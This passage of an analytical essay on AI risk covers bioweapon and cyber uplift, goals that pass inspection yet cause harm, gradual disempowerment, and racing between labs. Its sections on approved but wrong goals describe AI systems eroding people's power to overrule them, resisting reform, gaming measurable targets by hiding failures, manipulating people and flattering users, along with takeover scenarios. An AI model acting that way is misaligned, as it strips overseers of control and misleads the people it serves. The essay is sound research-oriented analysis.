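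A newer trial adds little evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people with no relevant expertise tried to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether the company's Beam model helped them more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. A trial of 20 people is too small to support that conclusion, especially when it was meant to compare one model with another. The company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

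Organised groups may be a bigger worry than novices. Chan and colleagues expect such groups to make better use of AI than lone attackers, since they can pool skills and equipment. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

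In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the judgement depends mostly on evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, Anthropic could have placed the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

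These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial. A novice who can't keep cells alive gains little from expert advice about designing a weapon, but a team that already has a working laboratory could gain a lot. The evidence suggests that people with more skill and money would benefit first, but none of it shows that AI has put a recipe for ruin within anyone's reach.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

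If the most capable models stayed on their developers' servers, the developers could at least monitor who used them and refuse some requests. This protection lasts only until somebody publishes the weights of a similar model. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

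The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open models are also much cheaper to run, and AISI warns that the shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare. A company that makes its model refuse every harmful cyber request may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, unless open-weight developers find a safeguard that users can't remove.

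A later test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model yet at offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. We can't infer from a gap in scores how many months behind a model is, so this result doesn't overturn the July estimate. It does show that an open model can match an older closed one and still be well short of the best. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without anyone having to remove its safeguards.

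Keeping all weights private would also have drawbacks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Nielsen somewhat reluctantly favours publishing the most advanced models, because outsiders can test them more openly and aggressively. He holds this view with low confidence, and it is in tension with his fear that dangerous abilities will spread.

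### Whether institutions could keep up

Nielsen thinks the best reply is that society will adapt. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and police can watch for people who mean harm, and all of them will have advanced AI to help. He grants that this approach has worked for thousands of technologies, because people noticed early problems and dealt with them before they became disasters.

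Much of this reply's strength comes from controls on materials. An AI system can explain how a nuclear weapon works, but the user would still need uranium. In biology, Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis, the step that turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule, as a natural place for a safeguard. Bostrom suggests leaving synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. This could work no matter how many people have an unrestricted AI system, although Chan and colleagues warn that AI-assisted design is already straining current screening methods.

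AI could also strengthen defence directly. The tools that raise concerns about biological weapons can speed up work on vaccines and diagnostic tests, and a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's developers fix them.

Nielsen answers that adaptation works only if abilities improve slowly enough for institutions to respond, and he thinks superintelligence could bring changes that are too sudden. Even experts can fail to anticipate such changes. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that defence may be harder than attack. Nothing guarantees a defence against every weapon, or an affordable one.

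He uses fire as an example of a cheap way to cause great damage. In 2014, the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire. These figures also support his opponents, because they show that by spending about five times as much on defence as it loses, a society can live with a destructive technology that anybody can use for free. But a fire that burns down a town doesn't spread around the world, and people had thousands of years to learn how to contain fire.

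The reply seems strong for the next few years, at least for biological weapons made by amateurs, but it gets weaker the faster AI improves. It is weaker still for coups, because the institutions people expect to adapt are usually governments, courts and armies, which are what the attackers are trying to control. If the attackers succeeded, nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

Stronger policing could also reduce one of the two dangers while increasing the other. Bostrom thinks that a general ability to deal with technologies like the easy bomb would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. Martin warns that surveillance introduced for a good reason could expand until it supports a totalitarian state. Inspection might ease this tradeoff a little. If independent inspectors could confirm that a monitoring system looked only for weapons and reported nothing else, people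 would have less reason to fear it. But the government running the system would have to keep letting the inspectors in after it had the power to refuse.

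## Goals that pass inspection and still lead to disaster

An owner who tells his purchasing system to forge invoices knows he is asking for something bad, but people can also ask for something harmful that they believe is good. An *approved but wrong goal* is one that inspectors read correctly and accept, but that still does great harm when an AI pursues it. This can happen without anyone deceiving the inspectors or having bad intentions.

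A goal could pass inspection and still lead to disaster because it leaves out something important, or because the inspectors don't foresee what pursuing it will involve. Disaster could also happen when each system has a harmless goal but the systems' combined effect is harmful.

### A goal that leaves something out

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and starved because his food did too. An inspector could have read his wish correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the story to introduce a mathematical model of what happens when a machine pursues only some of the things a person cares about.

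In the model, the state of the world is a list of L features, and the person cares about all of them. The person gives the machine a score that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. The main assumptions are:

1. The person's utility, U, goes up whenever any feature goes up and the others stay the same.
2. The features compete for shared resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also goes up with every feature, so nobody can raise all of them forever.
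3. Each feature has a minimum that it can't fall below.
4. The score goes up with every feature it mentions, and the machine keeps raising it as far as it can.

The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature that counts toward its score. The score would go up, so the state could not be final. The machine lowers the omitted features only because they use resources that it could spend on its score.

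This isn't necessarily a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second result gives conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. (Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) Then optimizing any score that omits a feature will eventually bring the person's utility down to that level or lower, provided the omitted feature's minimum is low enough. Diminishing returns are a common reason for the compactness condition to hold, because they mean that trading away more and more of one thing for another eventually stops being worthwhile.

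Suppose the furniture maker lets his system decide how to divide $100 per table between appearance (a) and durability (d), so a + d = 100. He gives it the goal of making tables that look as good as possible, because customers judge them in the showroom. But he also wants the tables to last. A table is worth nothing to him if it collapses or is too ugly to sell, so we can write its value to him as a × d.

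| Spent on appearance | Spent on durability | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 1,600 |
| $50 | $50 | 2,500 |
| $80 | $20 | 1,600 |
| $95 | $5 | 475 |
| $100 | $0 | 0 |

At first the tables improve, and the owner has good reason to think he chose the right goal. Once spending on appearance passes $50, pursuing the same goal makes them worse. An inspector would find the same goal at every stage. If a safety rule required at least $20 of spending on durability, the owner would end up no worse off than when he started, which is why the theorem requires a low minimum.

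A bigger budget wouldn't help, because a system with $200 would spend it all on appearance. So we can't assume that AI will protect the things we forgot to mention just by making us richer. Somebody or something still has to direct part of the new wealth towards them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two features the score includes. These results come from assumed formulas, not data from a real platform.

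The theorem applies to a machine that optimises without limit while nobody intervenes, and it gives no timescale for the damage. A system that optimised less thoroughly might stop near the best point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the model among several works on limiting optimisation as a protection against badly specified goals. But customers will often pay more for a system that gets closer to the goal they gave it.

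### Correcting the omission

The obvious reply is that people can correct an omission once they see it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work. In a second version of their model, the person can change the score at regular intervals. The person should choose the features that currently matter most for the resources they use, which means those with the highest value of

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

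When the system is spending $20 on appearance and $80 on durability, an extra dollar spent on appearance adds about 80 to the table's value, while one spent on durability adds about 20. So appearance is the right goal at the start. At $50 each, the two gains are equal, and the owner should tell the system to stop there.

This guarantees improvement only if the machine doesn't waste resources, prevent the person from changing its score, or change the world too quickly for people to react. If it wastes resources, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

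Suppose the system moves $1 per table from durability to appearance every week, and the owner reviews its goal once a year. At the first review it is spending $72 on appearance and $28 on durability, for a value of 2,016. He should have acted sooner, but he is still better off than when he started. If it moves $5 a week, spending on durability reaches zero after 16 weeks, and he sells worthless tables for the rest of the year.

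Inspection would help with one of these conditions, since it could reveal whether a system would resist having its goal changed. But the model also assumes that the person can see the whole state of the world, including the omitted features, and knows how much each one matters. Inspecting the goal provides neither. It would show that the goal was "appearance", and the owner would have to realise for himself that durability was missing.

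He would probably find out by testing the tables or hearing from angry customers. So the reply works well when an omission causes harm that appears quickly and is easy to notice. It works less well if the tables take ten years to collapse, because he could sell thousands before the first complaint.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged. This would prevent the damage in their model, but they acknowledge that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

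### Plans that people can't check

Inspectors might also understand a goal completely but not the plan a system would use to achieve it. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in items 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, his essay for MIRI. In item 28, he argues that an AI smarter than us in some domain will consider options we don't, so we can't check them all ourselves. In item 29, he adds that an AI's outputs affect us only after passing through the real world, which nobody fully understands, so we can't tell from the outputs whether their consequences will be good.

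Item 30 applies this to what he calls a "pivotal act", an act large enough to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people can't already do this themselves, the AI's plan will have to use facts they don't know. He thinks an AI whose plans we could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain, and so too weak to carry out a pivotal act.

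He later compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they have never heard of.

These three items are arguments against judging an AI by its plans, and they are considerably weaker if people can inspect its goals and judge it by those instead. People could then know what outcome the AI was working towards even if they couldn't follow its moves, as with the chess grandmaster.

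But a goal can look acceptable only because the inspectors have a narrow idea of how a system would pursue it. Suppose the furniture maker approves the goal of keeping the firm's real costs low, thinking of negotiations with sawmills. Two years later, a more capable system with the same goal invents a cheap wood treatment that gives off a harmful vapour after a decade. He could read the recipe, but he never considered what the goal would mean for a system that could do chemistry. By approving a goal, he in effect approves every plan that would serve it, including plans nobody has thought of yet.

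If the owner had a system that wanted what he would want on reflection, it would warn him about the vapour. Even a system that just answered questions honestly would help a lot, because people can often understand a plan's results without understanding how the plan works. The visitor from the thirteenth century may not follow the physics but will understand "this will make the room cold".

**This is the reply to approved but wrong goals that most clearly needs more than inspection.** Inspection could confirm that a system wants what its owner would want on reflection, but someone would first have to give it that goal. That requires level four, where people can set goals as well as read them.

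Yudkowsky doubts that developers can do this in time. In item 24, he distinguishes two approaches. One is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, so that it can safely act without their permission. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach such a system on the first try. The other is to build a system that doesn't share all their values but lets them correct it. He thinks accepting correction conflicts with how a capable system reasons. He also warns against confusing the two.

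The reply comes close to this confusion because it assumes the system will both have excellent judgement and ask before acting. A system with excellent judgement might conclude that the owner would, on reflection, want it to go ahead without asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related argument that a single system constrained to protect people's welfare could find it rational to erode their ability to overrule it, leaving them with formal authority but without the capacity to use it. The paper compares the result to Tocqueville's description of a mild, fatherly government that keeps its citizens in "perpetual childhood".

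Inspectors who found that an AI system wanted to promote human welfare might well approve it, even though that goal omits people's power to say no. They could require the goal to include this power and check that it did, but only if they thought of it first.

But the reply works even if the system lacks a perfect copy of human values. A system that reliably mentioned the largest harms and waited for an answer would prevent many disasters, even if it judged smaller harms poorly. Developers would still have to build the system to do this, but that is much less demanding than Yudkowsky's first approach.

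### When every system serves its owner

So far we have considered one system at a time. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes how a whole society could go wrong by giving its AI systems goals that are easy to measure.

You can find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work. You can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives. Institutions already tend to favour the easier goals. Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse, because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for reaching any target they can measure.

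He gives the example of police who use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first this might improve policing, but eventually it could lead to hiding failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. Advisers might likewise manipulate investors into thinking their money is changing the world.

These are the omitted features of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model on a much larger scale. An inspector might read that a police system wanted to reduce complaints and see nothing wrong, because that is a reasonable goal for a police force.

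Christiano agrees that people will be able to correct such problems for a while by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses. But he thinks society will become too complex for people to manage without AI. They will then use AI to make the corrections too, and judge that AI by another easily measured target. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would resist any large attempt at reform. If so, the condition that machines mustn't stop people from changing the machines' goals would fail for society as a whole, even if every system would accept a new goal from its owner.

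In the comments on the essay, Christiano adds that this failure might not look alarming. He thinks developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to do things that would look acceptable on video. But the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong, and people would have to understand very complicated facts to see the problem.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose the same influence even without poor measures. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part in them. Companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, so both have a reason to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content. If AI can do almost everything people do, and do it better, institutions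 will lose that reason.

Suppose all the firms in the furniture maker's town replace their staff with AI systems, each because the others are doing it. Every system does exactly what its owner wants, so an inspector who examined them all would find nothing to object to. The workers used to have some power because they could strike or take their skills elsewhere, and the town council listened to them because their taxes funded it. Now the council is funded by taxes on the firms' AI profits, so it loses little by neglecting the former workers.

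The council might not protect the workers' jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying the government and persuading the public, and the resulting policies help them replace more people. Owners who don't replace people lose business to competitors that do. Competition between states has a similar effect, and Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily.

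A coup plotter would benefit from the same change, but here people lose their influence without anyone having set out to take it.

The evidence for all this is thin. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) claims to provide the first large-scale evidence that conversations with AI assistants can have meaningful potential to disempower users, though it also expects assistants to empower people in many cases. It studies individuals and leaves structural changes to society for later work, so it doesn't test whether institutions would stop depending on people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The criticism is fair, because employers and governments would still need people if AI stalled while people were still better at many jobs.

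### Whether people could vote, regulate or refuse

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people would still be able to vote. They could elect governments that ban AI from critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only if they have a record of being trustworthy. Those governments could also require developers to vary how they train their systems, so that the systems don't all end up with the same goals. They could tax AI-run companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs.

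Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes matter less when the state doesn't need the voters. But pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many do no paid work, yet governments still take great care not to offend them, which suggests that the right to vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. The counterexample is only partial because people of working age still staff the courts, the police and the army, and most of them expect to become pensioners.

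The most detailed reply is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a self-described set of rough notes. It points out that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who will be human by default. If they do, governments can tax those wages heavily. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed, even if AI made all of them.

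The essay also expects that if alignment is solved, a small group will keep power while everyone else loses it. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. Honest and extremely capable AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control and help them agree on how to prevent it. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

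This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for the former workers in the furniture maker's town, who own no shares in the firms. They might be little better off if a few owners kept control permanently than if nobody had it.

The same essay describes how the honest advisers might fail. Hundreds of companies compete to sell AI products, and many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still pay for honest ones, but others treat their warnings as an attack. The people who want the truth become a shrinking minority.

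Inspection wouldn't necessarily prevent this. It would let a customer distinguish an honest assistant from a flattering one, which is hard today, and some people would choose differently as a result. But a customer who wants flattery could see that an assistant aims to please him and buy it for that reason.

### Whether there would be time to correct the mistake

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that because the harm would arrive gradually, people would come to understand it better and could respond with much more powerful tools than they have now. A mistake that takes effect slowly is easier to correct than a sudden takeover, but only if people notice it before it becomes irreversible.

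*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or handing over control for a while isn't enough by itself. Suppose the furniture maker wants a human to do the purchasing again. He can switch in a week if the old clerk lives nearby and remembers the suppliers. But if nobody in the country has done the job for twenty years, and all the suppliers deal only with other AI systems, he may not be able to switch at all.

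Christiano describes this problem on a larger scale in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back.

*the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* notes that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might not take many years. In his comments, Christiano suggests that a robot takeover could come around a year after things go badly wrong, because he expects dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before explosive technological change.

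Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that this intermediate period of partial human control would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned systems and undo most of the damage from technologies such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future.

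If Shulman is right, much depends on whether the first very capable systems will help people correct their mistakes. Inspection would be especially valuable then, because people could check that the systems advising them weren't working against reform. People would still have to ask for the right reforms and put them into effect. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could miss a one-year opportunity even if all its advisers were honest.

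## Whether proof of safety would slow competing developers or speed them up

A developer that finds a dangerous goal in its own system may run the system anyway. It would keep most of the profit and prestige from reaching powerful AI first, but bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, which everybody would share. An inspection that finds no dangerous goal could also add risk, because a developer that feels safer may go faster.

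### Racing with open eyes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical AI labs that know exactly how dangerous their work is. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable. The race begins with a system that can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize.

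The racing labs use half of their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all had to follow a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent.

If one lab adopts the slower pace alone while the other two carry on, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25 to about 39 per cent on Gan's figures. But the lab finishes 51 months after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its expected payoff drops by almost 30 per cent, so it has good reason to go back to racing. Gan calculates that the rivals would slow down somewhat in response, but the risk of catastrophe would still be 57 per cent. One lab slowing down alone achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule does.

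We can also ask how much safer a month of delay has to make things before a lab will accept it. Gan measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rates of catastrophe added together. Under the common rule, the labs wait another month if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab waits only if it lowers the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

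Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each lab considers only one Nth of the hazard it adds. With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab demands a reduction of about 8.3 per cent, 33 times what the common rule requires, and the prize accounts for most of the difference.

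These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from a risk of 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, which is still a large improvement, though much smaller than in the original scenario.

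Gan also assumes that misalignment causes the catastrophe, and inspection could make misalignment less likely, so we can't use his model to judge how dangerous a race would be once inspection worked. The model does show that labs can race recklessly without being ignorant or deceived. Even the common rule accounts only for the labs' own losses, so people outside the labs might want them to go slower still.

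### How people behaved in a simulated race

People may not make decisions the way labs in a model do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies competing to develop a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 units.

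However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often. Each player could see the other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

People in all three groups often chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a maximum risk of 90 per cent would make people more careful than one of 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

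The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In an analysis of 2,888 decisions, players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. This difference was just statistically significant when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not when it did not (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their planned predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. On average, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves players faster.

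A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared harm that matters so much in Gan's model. If anything, bearing all the harm themselves should have made players more careful. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a rival's risky behaviour even when they can see the danger to themselves.

### When more safety leads to more risk

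*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because something has become safer, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that applies the idea to AI, the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR, where driving slightly faster can win the race.

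The essay uses a simple model with one developer and no rivals. Other people do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, measured by how much the developer benefits if nothing goes wrong. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is

e^(−C/S),

so it falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe. The expected payoff is therefore

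(C + k) × e^(−C/S).

A small increase in C makes survival more valuable, by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit. It also makes survival less likely, by a proportion of 1/S per unit. The developer should keep raising C until the two are equal, which gives

C = S − k.

If S is less than k, the best choice is to deploy nothing. Otherwise, substituting this value of C into the first formula gives a survival probability of e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is zero, this is 37 per cent however much safety work anyone does, because the developer offsets any extra safety by increasing C. When k is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival towards 37 per cent. More safety work raises the chance only if k is negative, which means the developer thinks life without AI would be worse than a catastrophe.

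The table shows what happens when k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |

The developer is acting in its own interest. Without a limit, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 even as the chance of survival falls. It trades the added safety for more capability, which may be bad for people who share the risk but get less of the benefit.

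The limit is the most capability a developer would want to deploy if safety were no concern. It might depend on how many chips the developer has, what researchers know how to build, or when further improvement stops being worthwhile. Once the developer reaches the limit, extra safety reduces the risk because the developer can't use it to deploy more capability.

Flying followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early safety improvements led many more people to fly. But passengers today would gain very little from a more reckless flight, so later improvements have made each flight much safer.

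Whether proof of safety would backfire depends on how much developers are holding back. A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI developers weren't holding back much, so safety work would make everyone safer. The essay's author largely agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive tool for exploring AI races, concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care much about safety, because such companies are already near the limit of what they can build. In the tool's model, more careful companies may respond to a modest safety breakthrough by competing harder until the benefit is gone. A breakthrough could even make the world less safe overall, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group considers very unlikely to hold.

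The racing labs in Gan's model are already fairly close to their top speed. Even if they put 95 per cent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, they would finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed, but the labs speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. With larger improvements, speeding up also cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

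A partial offset like this seems most likely. *Notes on risk compensation* reaches a similar view about safety work in general, because such work usually seems to help when people measure its effects. Developers also need time to respond, and until they do, the improvement makes everyone safer.

Unlike safety work, inspection shows a developer how dangerous a system is, and its effect depends on what the developer believed before. Suppose S is really 2, but an overconfident developer thinks it is 4. With no limit on capability, the developer chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival is 22 per cent. If inspection reveals the truth, the developer cuts C to 1, and the chance rises to 61 per cent. If the developer had instead been too pessimistic and thought S was 1, it would have deployed nothing. Learning the truth would then lead it to raise C to 1, lowering the chance of survival from 100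 to 61 per cent.

Inspection could also make developers overconfident. Inspectors who find nothing wrong with a system's goals still don't know what users will ask it to do, and they can approve a goal that turns out to be harmful. A developer that treated a clean inspection as proof that deployment was safe would overestimate S.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures could do harm even if nobody responds to them by taking more risk. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

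Cappelen and colleagues apply this to AI in three steps. First, a serious failure, which they suggest defining as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Third, safety measures delay the first failure, which gives AI time to become more powerful. If all three steps are right, we should expect safety measures to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle whose conclusion most people will find implausible, and they ask which step we would reject.

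The first step of the argument is the weakest. Suppose the climber has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, and chalk halves it. On a cliff that goes up forever, she is certain to fall eventually, but chalk raises the average number of steps she takes before falling from about 100 to about 200. If the cliff has only 50 steps, chalk raises her chance of reaching the top from 61 to 78 per cent. These figures match those in the model with limited capability, because in both cases extra safety can't take anyone past a fixed point.

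Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on people and devices that can fail. They add that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, whereas causing damage doesn't require precision. Even if AI also strengthened our defences, a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems were powerful enough. These are good reasons to expect a serious failure if AI keeps getting more powerful indefinitely, but weaker reasons to expect one before AI reaches a level at which people choose to stop.

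The chalk comparison also fits poorly when inspection reveals a problem. A developer that learns its system has dangerous aims might ignore the warning, but it wouldn't speed up because of it. The comparison works better when the system looks safe, since that reassurance could encourage the developer to move faster.

### When danger produces restraint

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, which makes restraint much easier to sustain.

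In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed g, and a firm's capability advances at any speed from 0 to 1. No disaster can happen while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

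In the simplest version, the hazard has a constant value λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. There are then three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a policy of keeping pace with safety, and racing is stable.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or keeping pace can be stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and constant racing isn't.

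Suppose α = 2 and β = 1, and safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. The dividing lines are then at 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is 0.3, the firms race, and if they race forever at that constant hazard, they are certain to meet a disaster eventually. If the hazard is 1.2, each firm has enough to lose that constant racing stops being stable, even though neither cares about anyone else's losses.

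Inspection can therefore make firms more or less likely to race. If it makes unsafe capability less dangerous, λ falls and they become more likely to race. If it speeds up safety research, g rises and they become less likely to race, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. With g at 0.9, the dividing lines fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the hazard of 0.3 that previously produced a race is now high enough to rule out constant racing.

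Bad news has a simpler effect. If inspection shows both firms that the hazard is higher than they believed, they have more reason to hold back. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, but it requires each firm to be able to see what the other is doing.

### Agreements that rivals can check

Leaders of AI companies have said they would rather slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

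The middle case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fits this situation well. Each firm will keep pace with safety if the other does, but will race if the other races. Reassurance matters most here, and it is harder to get when cheating takes time to discover. Developers often use new systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn for some time that they have broken an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in a large part of this middle range, the agreement holds only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds. If the hazard is low enough, even instant discovery doesn't help, and if it is high enough, firms can keep pace with safety however long the delay.

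*Racing to Ruin*, however, describes a model in which a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. Better monitoring lets a firm wait until it sees its rival stop before stopping itself. At middling levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have. A larger improvement makes early stopping possible again.

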